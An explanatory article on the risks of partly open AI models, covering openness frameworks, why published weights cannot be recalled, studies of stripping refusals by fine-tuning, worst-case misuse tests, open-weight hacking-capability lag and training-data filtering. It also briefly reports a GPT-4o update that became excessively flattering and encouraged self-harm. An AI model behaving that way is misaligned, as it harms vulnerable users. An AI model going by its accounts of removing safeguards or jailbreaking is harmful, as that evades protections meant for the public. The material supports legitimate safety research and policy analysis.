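# Risks of partly open AI systems: malicious use, security weaknesses and gaps in accountability and oversight

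## What is a partly open AI system?

A partly open AI system is one whose developer releases some components to the public and withholds others. Usually the developer publishes the weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves, and withholds the training data, the training code or the safeguards used in the developer's own service. Outsiders can then download and run the model, but they cannot trace how it was made.

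Partly open AI systems fall between closed models and fully open ones. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets other people use the model through a hosted service. Fully open models, which are rare, come with their weights, training data, code and documentation. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever else the developer withholds. According to *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on the Swiss model family Apertus 1.5, even the strongest openly released models typically come as weights without the data, code and recipes behind them. Some developers do the reverse, publishing code or data but keeping the weights private.

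### The parts of an AI system

The *Inkling Model Card* (2026), which the American company Thinking Machines Lab published with its model Inkling on 15 July 2026, gives figures for some of these parts.

- Weights are the numbers that training sets, 975 billion of them in Inkling. Whoever holds them can run the model on any suitable computer and change its behaviour by training it further.
- The architecture is the plan of the calculations in which the weights take part. Inkling has 66 layers, and in most of its bulk each token (a word or piece of a word) passes through only 6 of 256 specialised blocks, plus 2 that handle every token. With the plan alone, a holder can build a similar model but gets none of the learned behaviour.
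- Training data are the text, images and sound from which the model learned. A holder can search them for private information, copyrighted work or material that someone planted.
- Training code is the software, with its settings, that turned the data into weights. A holder can repeat the training, vary it, and check the developer's account of it.
- Serving software loads the weights and turns a user's request into an answer. A holder can offer the model to other people and look for flaws in the software itself.
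- Safeguards are any measures meant to stop harmful use. Developers train some into the model, such as a habit of refusing dangerous requests, and place others around it, such as a filter on what goes in and comes out. A person who controls a filter can tune it, study it for gaps or switch it off.
- Documentation describes the model's origin, abilities and limits, chiefly in a model card. A reader can use it to judge whether the model suits a task, as far as the developer's account is accurate.
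- The licence sets the legal terms. Under a permissive one such as Apache 2.0, a holder may use, change and redistribute the material, including for profit.

Weights, architecture and serving software are enough to run a model. The training data and code add little to what an ordinary user can do with it, but they matter a great deal for understanding why it behaves as it does.

People who have a model's files may still be unable to use them. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release, which is whether a component is available, from access, which depends on the money, hardware and skill needed to use it. In the larger of Inkling's two published formats, each weight takes two bytes, so the model fills about 1.95 terabytes of memory. Thinking Machines Lab lists sixteen Nvidia H200 processors as one way to hold it. At the rough 2025 price of $32,000 each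 given in *Beyond Release*, these would cost about $512,000. A compressed version needs only eight, which a user can rent. Apertus 1.5 is far smaller. Xu and colleagues report that its 70-billion-weight version, once compressed, fits on a single 96-gigabyte processor.

### Fine-tuning, hosted access and marginal risk

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data to change its behaviour. The trainer collects prompts paired with the desired answers, then adjusts the model's weights step by step until its answers resemble the examples. This takes far less data than the original training. OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, sets a minimum of 10 examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500.

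A person with the weights can fine-tune a model on their own or rented hardware, with nobody else involved. A customer of a hosted service instead uploads examples, the company updates the weights, and the customer gets back a name with which to call the new model. The weights never leave the company. The method is the same in both cases and can be used for good or harm. Training that teaches a model a hospital's vocabulary can also remove its refusals. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their own release could be used for harm as well as good.

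Hosted access means using a model on the provider's computers, where the provider can monitor and filter requests and cut off users. Solaiman and colleagues note that a model on a user's own machine is harder or impossible to monitor, so a malicious user can adapt it unobserved. Many open-weight models are also available through hosted access. For example, Thinking Machines Lab offers Inkling through Tinker, its fine-tuning service, and other companies host it too. Controls on those services affect only the people who choose to use them.

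Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. If a fraudster can already write a convincing email with last year's free model, this year's model adds little risk of that kind. Thinking Machines Lab, for example, concluded that Inkling posed no material increase in risk beyond "what's already available in the open-weight ecosystem". The estimate depends heavily on the baseline. A release will usually look less risky when compared with other open-weight models than with a world that has none, so a careful procedure for scoping a release has to fix the baseline at the start.

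### Ways of classifying openness

In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, whose site hosts many open models, proposed a six-level scale of access to AI systems. A fully closed system stays inside the developer's organisation. In a gradual or staged release, the developer widens access in steps, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019. Hosted access lets people use the model through the developer's interface, and cloud-based or API access lets them connect their own programs to it (the term "hosted access" often covers both). Downloadable access lets users run the model on their own machines, and a fully open system includes all its components, even the training data. Solaiman argued that as a system becomes more open, its developer has less control over risk and outsiders can audit it more easily.

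The scale is weak for judging partly open systems because so many of them sit on one step. A developer who publishes only the weights and one who also publishes the training code and half the data both offer "downloadable access".

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation that supports open-source software, takes an inventory instead. Under its Model Openness Framework (2024), which White, Haddad and colleagues drew up, an assessor checks a model against a list of components, each with a suitable open licence, and assigns it to a class:

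- Class III, Open Model: the architecture, the final weights, a technical report, evaluation results, and cards that describe the model and its data.
- Class II, Open Tooling: all of that, plus the code for training, running and evaluating the model.
- Class I, Open Science: all of that, plus the training data themselves and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

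*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, a United Nations University report by Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026), recommends this framework as the reference standard for judging the openness of AI systems that governments might share as public goods.

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the accepted definition of open-source software, published its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024 as a yes-or-no test. Anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. To make modification possible, the developer must supply the weights, the code used to train and run the system, and "data information". This last requirement was contentious because it does not oblige the developer to publish the training data. The developer must instead describe all the data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system,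 and list which data are public or for sale and where to get them. Defenders pointed out that a hospital or a publisher often cannot lawfully hand over its data, and that under a stricter rule almost no system would qualify. Critics, including the Software Freedom Conservancy, replied that people cannot fully study or rebuild a system from a description of data they cannot obtain.

The schemes disagree most over training data, and they can't be ranked simply by strictness. A developer can reach Class III while keeping all the data and training code private, which would fail the Open Source Initiative's test, but Class I requires releasing the data themselves, which that test does not. The schemes also disagree on whether openness comes in degrees. Both disagreements reflect different views of what openness is for. Weights under a permissive licence provide most of what people need to use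 and adapt a model, but weights alone are of rather little help in checking it.

Conditions on use also make it harder to decide whether a system is open. Apertus publishes its data and code, but users in an Open Source Initiative forum thread titled *Apertus* questioned whether the previous version could meet the definition, because its acceptable use policy (a developer's list of forbidden uses) adds obligations that the Apache licence lacks. Xu and colleagues count five axes of openness: weights, data, code, recipes and "values", meaning the published principles that guide the model's behaviour.

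None of these schemes measures how dangerous a model is. A weak model can be fully open and nearly harmless, while a dangerous model can score poorly on openness even though its weights are freely available.

### Three systems compared

The table compares Inkling with a fully open system and a closed one. The fully open system is Apertus 1.5, which the Swiss AI Initiative released on 24 July 2026, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026). Its technical report followed in October. Users must accept conditions on the smaller model's card, Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, before downloading that model. The closed system is Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Fine-tuning for it has been generally available to customers since 20 November 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*.

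| Component | Inkling | Apertus 1.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Public | Public once the user accepts terms; intermediate checkpoints too | Private |
| Architecture | Public | Public | Not public in enough detail to rebuild |
| Training data | Private; broad categories only | Public, with a list of every dataset | Private |
| Training code | Not part of the release | Public | Private |
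| Serving software | Outside tools such as vLLM and SGLang | Public, modified versions of vLLM and Transformers | Private; the model runs on Google's service |
| Safeguards | Trained-in refusals; filters are the deployer's job | Trained-in refusals; no output filter | Under Google's control on its own servers |
| Documentation | Model card and a general statement on data | Technical report, model cards, data summary, charter of values | Public guides for developers |
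| Licence and terms | Apache 2.0, plus an acceptable use policy | Apache 2.0, plus an acceptable use policy | Google's terms of service |
| Fine-tuning | On any suitable hardware, or through Tinker | On any suitable hardware | Only on Google's service |
| Can the developer withdraw it? | No | No | Yes |
| Described by | Thinking Machines Lab | Xu and colleagues; Swiss AI | Google Cloud |

Inkling and Apertus look alike to someone who only wants to run or alter a model, but they differ in how much their developers disclose about what went into them. Thinking Machines Lab's *Training Data Documentation* describes general practices, "not specific to any single model", and names no dataset. The programmer and writer Simon Willison, in a post the day after the release (Willison (2026), in *Inkling*), found "almost nothing of interest in it". Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first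 AI model* (2026) reported that the company's final training phase used data generated by other open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model card mentions synthetic data but does not name Kimi K2.5 as a source, an omission that matters to adopters who worry about what one model might inherit from another.

Full openness has limits too. The Apertus team tested by hand whether its models would help with weapons, cyberattacks and similar misuse. Xu and colleagues explain that the team keeps the test criteria private because they could help a malicious reader. A public list of datasets also does not guarantee a good summary of them. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, assessed the training-data summary that the team prepared on the European Commission's template and gave it grades of C and C+ in *Apertus v1.5*.

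Gemini's column shows that a model can be customisable without being open. Google's customers can change how the model behaves without having a copy of it.

### "Open source" and openwashing

Developers and journalists often call open-weight models "open source", for several reasons. In software, source code is the form in which a programmer changes a program. Someone who wants to change a model's behaviour usually adjusts the weights rather than retraining it from the original data, so on this view the weights are the source. Developers also use software licences for their models, as Inkling's and Apertus's developers did. The label brings developers goodwill and can lighten their legal duties under European law.

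Model weights are harder to inspect than source code. A programmer can read source code and see what a program will do. Weights are closer to the compiled program that a computer runs. People can run, modify and probe them, but cannot tell from them which data shaped them or why.

Critics use the term "openwashing" for claiming credit for openness while withholding the parts of a system that would allow scrutiny. In *Rethinking Open Source Generative AI* (2024), Liesenfeld and Dingemanse surveyed more than 45 systems along 14 dimensions and found that many so-called open-source models were open-weight at best. The most significant omission was information about training data. Meta, a prominent target of the criticism, called its Llama models open source although its licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to seek separate permission, and the Open Source Initiative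 rejected the label. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse favoured judging each part of a system separately. The OSAI Index does this, with separate entries for the earlier Apertus's model card, data sheets, access and licence.

Thinking Machines Lab accurately calls Inkling an open-weights model, but a user has objected to its Apache label. The company's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) covers the weights and any modified version, applies to anyone who downloads them, and lets the company change the terms at any time. The Apache licence has no such restrictions. Posting on Thinking Machines Lab's Hugging Face page, the user argued that the company should either state the extra terms clearly alongside the licence or drop the Apache label. This seems a fair criticism of the labelling, however a court might interpret the policy.

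### Why nobody can recall published weights

A downloaded model is a complete working copy that runs without a connection to the developer, and whoever has it can make more copies. If the developer later finds a dangerous ability in the model, it can delete the original files and publish a better version, but the old copies will still work.

Inkling already has such a copy. A Hugging Face user named xlr8harder republished the model in *Inkling*, an "Independent Apache 2.0 Mirror", and declined to present the company's use policy as a condition of download. The page showed only 25 downloads in the previous month, so the copy's practical effect is probably slight. Still, one person was able to separate the weights from the developer's terms by using the site's duplication feature.

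Corrections to a model do not reach copies that people have already downloaded. When someone asks the Apertus team to remove personal data, the team updates the filters in its data pipeline and applies the change when it trains later weights. Swiss AI therefore advises users to download new weights every six months, but it cannot make them do so. Personal details that a model has memorised may remain in old copies indefinitely.

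A provider keeps control of a model it hosts. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, along with the versions that customers have fine-tuned from it. The company normally gives notice before it retires a model, but reserves the right to act faster when safety requires it. It is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform, and existing customers can create new training jobs there only until 6 January 2027.

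The same power is a disadvantage for those customers, who lose a model they tested and built on and have to start again with a replacement. Solaiman and colleagues count stable access to an unchanged version among the benefits of local hosting. Xu and colleagues make a similar case for public administrations, which may need a model whose behaviour is fixed and documented. Open weights are useful partly because they are permanent, but this also makes a mistaken release more harmful.

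### Three groups of risk

The risk of malicious use comes mainly from the parts of a system that a developer releases. Someone who has the model's weights can remove its refusals and run it without filters or monitoring by a provider.

Security weaknesses come largely from what the developer withholds. A company that adopts a model without access to its training data has limited ways to check whether someone has tampered with the model, for example by planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The downloaded files and the software used to run the model can also contain flaws.

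Gaps in accountability and oversight arise because a released system can involve several organizations. One company may train the model, another fine-tune it, a third host the result, and a fourth offer it to the public. Each sees only part of what happened, so a regulator or an injured person may struggle to establish which of them caused the harm.

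## What can malicious users do once model weights are public?

A malicious user with a model's weights can run the model in private, remove its refusals, train it for a harmful purpose and share the result. The danger depends mainly on how capable the model is and whether a similar one was already available.

### Which controls survive a download?

A company that offers hosted access has six main ways to control misuse, and nearly all of them rely on requests passing through its own computers.

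- Identity checks let a provider turn away customers it cannot verify, or keep its most capable models for approved ones. A developer can also ask people to identify themselves before they download weights, but anyone who passes the check can hand the files on.
- Input and output filters are separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, and an honest company may well want it. A malicious user just leaves it out. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, describe such tools as valuable to release but trivial to disable.
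- Usage monitoring lets a provider notice suspicious patterns across many requests. It ends with the download. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, add that developers then cannot trace misuse back to a source, and that users can strip out any hidden marks that would identify text or images as AI-generated.
- Account bans have no equivalent, because a downloaded model needs no account. A hosting company can still ban a customer, who can then switch to a private copy.
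- Patches reach every user of a hosted model at once. In April 2025, after outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o had made it excessively flattering and inclined to encourage self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. A correction to an open-weight model helps only those who choose to install it, and an attacker has no reason to.
- Withdrawal works only for a hosted model. With an open-weight model it can at most make new copies harder to find.

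None of the six would stop a determined attacker with a private copy, though they still limit casual misuse by people who use open-weight models through a hosting company.

Users also get around the controls on closed, hosted models. They use jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model ignore its safety training, or split a harmful task into pieces that look innocent. But the provider of a hosted model can respond if it notices the misuse, unlike a developer whose model weights are already public.

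### How easily can users remove refusals?

A model's tendency to refuse unsafe requests is part of its weights, so users can't simply leave it out as they could a separate filter, but they can remove it by tampering with the weights. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this to gpt-oss, an open-weight model from the company. The model then refused almost no unsafe requests and lost no general ability on tests such as a set of difficult science questions.

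Removing a model's safeguards takes very few resources compared with building the model. Training the larger version of gpt-oss took 2.1 million processor-hours, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) removed refusals from a range of other models with 51 training examples and a single machine containing eight high-end processors. The machine could handle even the 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1, once compressed. They also succeeded with a technique that needs no training. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so protections built into the weights can at best make tampering slower and more expensive.

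In cybersecurity, a model may have no refusals for malicious users to remove. Wallace and colleagues found that even the unmodified gpt-oss never refused their hacking tests. Most tasks in such tests look like ordinary security work, which developers want their models to do.

Refusals can also disappear by accident. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on common, harmless data can weaken them, so a well-meaning company may publish a less safe model without realising it.

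### Why one skilled group is enough

Removing refusals takes some skill, but only one person or group has to do it. They can then upload the altered model to a public site, where others can download it and run it with the same software as the original, without any training data or knowledge of fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues, whose framework comes partly from Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM open-weight models, acknowledge that a single modification can spread a compromised model to many users.

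Such copies are already common. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Not everyone who makes or downloads one means harm. Perplexity, an American search company, published an "uncensored" version of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in 2025, mainly so that it would answer questions on subjects the Chinese government censors. But models that don't refuse requests are equally available to fraudsters and researchers.

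Attackers can share altered copies of a model, so others can use them without having the skill to tamper with the model themselves. Developers therefore need to test for tampering by the most capable group willing to publish an altered copy, not just by a typical attacker working alone.

Hardware is the main limit on misuse. Tse and colleagues argue that the largest models take so much computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune that the added risk comes mostly from well-resourced attackers. For example, Inkling needs eight costly processors even when compressed. The argument is much weaker for smaller models. The larger gpt-oss model fits on one processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, according to OpenAI, and the smaller one needs only 16 gigabytes, about as much as an ordinary laptop has.

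Attackers who cannot afford the hardware to run a model can also rent it. Paying a hosting company for each request is cheapest, but the company may monitor those requests. Renting a server and loading the model onto it costs more but provides most of the privacy of owning the hardware.

### How much danger do refusals hold back?

Dombrowski and colleagues, who work at the research organisation FAR.AI, tried to measure what a malicious user gains by removing safeguards. They call the difference between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them the "safety gap". To estimate it, they multiplied two numbers:

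effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

Accuracy is the share of questions a model gets right on a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to weapons or cyberattacks. The questions are harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. The compliance rate is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers rather than refuses. For biology, the team used 283 such requests.

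The test used models from Meta's Llama 3 family, with between 1 billion and 405 billion weights. Accuracy on the biology questions rose with model size, from about 55% to about 85%, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. But the original models typically answered fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, while those with the safeguards removed answered up to 95%.

At 85% accuracy, a model that complies 5% of the time scores about 0.04, and one that complies 95% of the time scores about 0.81. A model with 55% accuracy cannot score more than 0.55, however often it complies. The gap widens as models grow because refusals suppress more knowledge in a large model than in a small one, and removing them makes that knowledge available. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, which range from 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights, showed the same pattern.

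The original models scored about the same at every size, apart from one Llama model that complied unusually often. A developer who tested only the version it planned to release would therefore see almost no increase in danger as its models became more knowledgeable. Dombrowski and colleagues reviewed what Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published and found no sign that any of them had tested their models with the safeguards removed.

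The score is a rough proxy, because answering multiple-choice questions is very different from carrying out an attack, and a model might handle dangerous questions less well than harmless ones. Tampering can also make models less capable: fine-tuned models did 10 to 30 percentage points worse on trivia questions, with the smallest losses in the largest models, though the technique that requires no training left quality about the same. These models date from 2024, so their absolute scores are of little use now. The finding that refusals hide knowledge without removing it will probably hold for longer, at least for models with ordinary safety training.

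### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Removing a model's refusals gives an attacker access only to its existing capabilities. A well-funded attacker might also train the model to be better at causing harm. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested how capable of harm such training could make it.

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own best training methods on the larger model, gpt-oss-120b. One version learned to research biology questions with a web browser and to find mistakes in laboratory procedures, among other tasks. Another, which had a browser and a computer terminal, practised on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a program or computer set up for the exercise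 and retrieves a hidden piece of text.

The team compared these versions with three Chinese open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. They chose o3 because OpenAI had already judged it to be below "High" capability, a level a model reaches in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. For the biology comparison, they used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what an attacker might get by jailbreaking the hosted model.

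The table combines results from the study and from OpenAI's model card, which used a slightly later version of gpt-oss.

| Test | Expert score | Result for the specially trained gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long written questions on creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts, below o3; the released model scored 0 because it refused |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory knowledge | 80% | About level with o3 |
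| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Below the experts and o3; slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | Below the experts and o3; above the other open-weight models |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | None | 3 percentage points below o3 |
| Attacks on five simulated networks, without hints | None | 0%, as for every model tested |

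The practical-knowledge scores are too close to show which model is better. Wallace and colleagues put their model one point above o3, but o3 ranks first in the model card. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests. On average, gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

The extra training helped much more in biology than in hacking, mostly because the biology model stopped refusing and made good use of the browser. The hacking model failed for more general reasons, such as wasting time or giving up on a promising approach. The team estimated that the hacking model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker looking for flaws in a copy of the software could perhaps make that many attempts, but so many attempts on someone else's live network would probably attract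 attention.

OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that even this version of gpt-oss did not reach "High" capability in either field. The researchers thought the release might add slightly to the biological capability already publicly available, and OpenAI published the weights.

The company was judging its own product, so its findings call for some caution. It did show a draft to outside experts, who made 22 recommendations, and it acted on 11 of them, including 9 of the 12 that the experts marked as most urgent. The comparison with other open-weight models was somewhat unfair to gpt-oss, because the team did not give those models any harmful training. But the team's training data were limited and its tools were simple, so a real attacker might have got more out of the model.

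A bigger difficulty is that the baseline changed during the study. SecureBio found that the specially trained gpt-oss generally beat DeepSeek R1, then the strongest open-weight model available. After Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out, OpenAI cited them as evidence that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what was publicly available. This is a fair use of marginal risk, but any developer can make the same argument about the next model. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each adding little risk, could together reach a dangerous level of risk, and they recommend considering absolute risk as well.

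### How far behind are open-weight models?

If open-weight models trail closed ones by a steady interval, today's closed models give some idea of what malicious users will soon be able to run in private. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has measured this lag for hacking. It first published figures in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

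AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, on 70 short tasks such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. The easiest 18 suited a technical person with little security experience, and the hardest 8 suited someone with more than ten years of it. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months before it. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

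AISI also tested whether the models could carry out a whole attack on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps across about 20 computers and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months before V4-Pro and was not a leading model even then. AISI puts the overall lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten in its unpublished tests through most of 2025. It treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks to test models on.

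The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. These prices are for hosted access, so running a private copy might cost more.

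Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released the same month, got further. AISI tested it with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. A closed model had first done this only in April, but the strongest now completed it in six or seven of ten attempts.

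Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reported in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that Kimi K3 solved some long hacking tasks from a set on which every publicly tested model had scored zero at the end of 2025. Irregular thought closed models were still better mainly in reliability, meaning they could keep a long operation going and recover from setbacks. That advantage matters less to an attacker who can try repeatedly and needs to succeed only once.

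On 8 December 2026 AISI reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had caught up at hacking with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 from June. The comparison used three new simulated networks with stronger security. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that on one network Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 never did. Each successful attack by Kimi cost about $42. The differences mean little with so few attempts, but the two models are clearly similar in ability.

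Kimi did not refuse any of the tasks, so AISI did not need to tamper with it. Anthropic restricts access to Mythos, and in June the American government ordered the company to bar all foreign nationals from using it. Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November, so within five months anyone with enough hardware had access to a capability that a government had tried to restrict.

Other estimates of how far open-weight models lag in hacking are similar. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Lyptus Research put the lag at about 5.7 months on a set of 291 tasks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an index from the research group Epoch AI and found that GLM-5.3 led open-weight models in October 2026. For abilities in general, Epoch AI estimates that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026.

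All these figures are approximate. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimates them slightly. Some other errors make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and found that the public tests understated the gap by almost half. The lag also depends on the threshold for success, since open-weight models tend to manage a task once well before they can do it reliably.

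AISI points out that the hacking figures do not carry over to biology. OpenAI's tests showed gpt-oss roughly level with o3 about four months after o3's release, but still behind the best closed models. By then, OpenAI had begun treating ChatGPT Agent as having "High" capability in biology. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that Anthropic said in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out that Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Four months later, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks. This does not show that it was equally good at biology, but it would be unwise to assume that biology is an exception to the general trend.

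### What does a lag of months mean for defenders?

The lag between closed and open models gives defenders a period when the most capable hacking models are still behind a provider's controls. They can use those models to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers have an equivalent without safeguards. Some attackers will jailbreak the closed models in the meantime, but providers can at least look for misuse and cut it off.

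A few months is not long for this work, because large organisations can take that long to install a single update across all their machines, and some equipment is never updated. The National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's adviser on computer security, expects the abilities of today's leading closed models to reach open-weight models in 2027, Martin reports. Those abilities include breaking into AISI's hardest simulated network, Zero Energy, which neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could do. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run with their safeguards off. None of these networks has people defending it, so the results don't show that a model could defeat a well-run security team.

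For some flaws the useful period is much shorter. The makers of Firefox publish the browser's code, including security fixes that have not yet reached users. An attacker can read a fix, work out the flaw and attack people who are still waiting for the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each, with each attack needing only one click from the victim. For these flaws, the period that matters to defenders is the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it, and a software maker has more control over that delay than over the pace of AI development.

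Defenders can use open-weight models too. Tse and colleagues point out that a security team can adapt one and run it on its own computers, without sending sensitive data to an outside company. It is uncertain whether this makes up for the help that attackers get. Zhang cites an early poll in which experts leaned towards thinking attackers have the advantage, at least in the short term, partly because a defender has to cover every opening and an attacker needs only one.

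Advance notice is probably less useful in biology than in software. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw within days, but developing a vaccine or getting DNA suppliers to screen their orders takes far longer. With several months' warning that open-weight models will soon be able to help a novice make a pathogen, defenders could start such work but in most cases would not finish it in time.

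## Can a developer make published weights harder to misuse?

A developer can make misuse harder by removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model to resist tampering, holding back part of the model, or widening access in steps. The developer has to do all of this before publishing the weights. None of these measures can reliably stop a determined attacker who has the weights, but filtering the training data can make some kinds of misuse considerably harder.

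In a March 2026 research agenda, Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models. The problems concern training data, tamper-resistant training, tests of tampering, staged deployment, and tracing models after release.

### Filtering the training data

Refusal training leaves a model's dangerous knowledge in place. Filtering the training data removes text on a dangerous subject before training starts, so the model never learns it. An attacker then has to teach the model the subject, which takes more data and computing power than removing its refusals.

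O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on models with 6.9 billion weights. They trained several from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some with filtered data and some with unfiltered data. The filtering was aimed at knowledge related to biological weapons, and they used facts about virology, genetic engineering and similar subjects as a fairly harmless stand-in.

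The filter had two stages. The first searched each document for terms from a list the team had compiled from 24,453 documents on the target subjects, and flagged any document with two or more of them. About 92% of documents passed. A flagged document could then go to the second stage, where a small language model judged whether it really dealt with the subject. The strictest version skipped this stage and removed every flagged document, including many harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power that training did.

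The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects but much worse on the target subjects. When they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others, they did no better than chance.

The team then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subjects, over about 10,000 updates of the weights. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid those added safeguards but did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

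The barrier is still low in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and Casper and colleagues note that thousands of steps may cost an attacker only tens of dollars. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data would be harder to get. The dataset they used, with its accompanying tests, cost over $200,000 to make, and a dataset of truly dangerous material might need scarcer expertise. But only one group has to assemble the data and retrain the model, because others can use the model once it is published.

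Filtering also fails when a user supplies the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant summary. A search tool could supply such text automatically, but the team points out that a person could also use one to find the text without a model, so the model may add little.

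This point is reasonable for isolated facts but less so for a long project, where much of the skill is knowing what to look for and how to use it. Human experts search technical literature better than novices do. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of whether large models with expert knowledge have the same advantage over those without it.

O'Brien and colleagues had some success using circuit breaking, which disrupts a finished model's processing of dangerous material, to stop models from using supplied text. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it worse at answering from the summaries. None of their defences worked against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

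Other evidence favours filtering. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of models at Anthropic. Accuracy relative to random guessing fell by 33% on a test of harmful capabilities, and the models kept their useful abilities. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, describes careful filtering as currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release.

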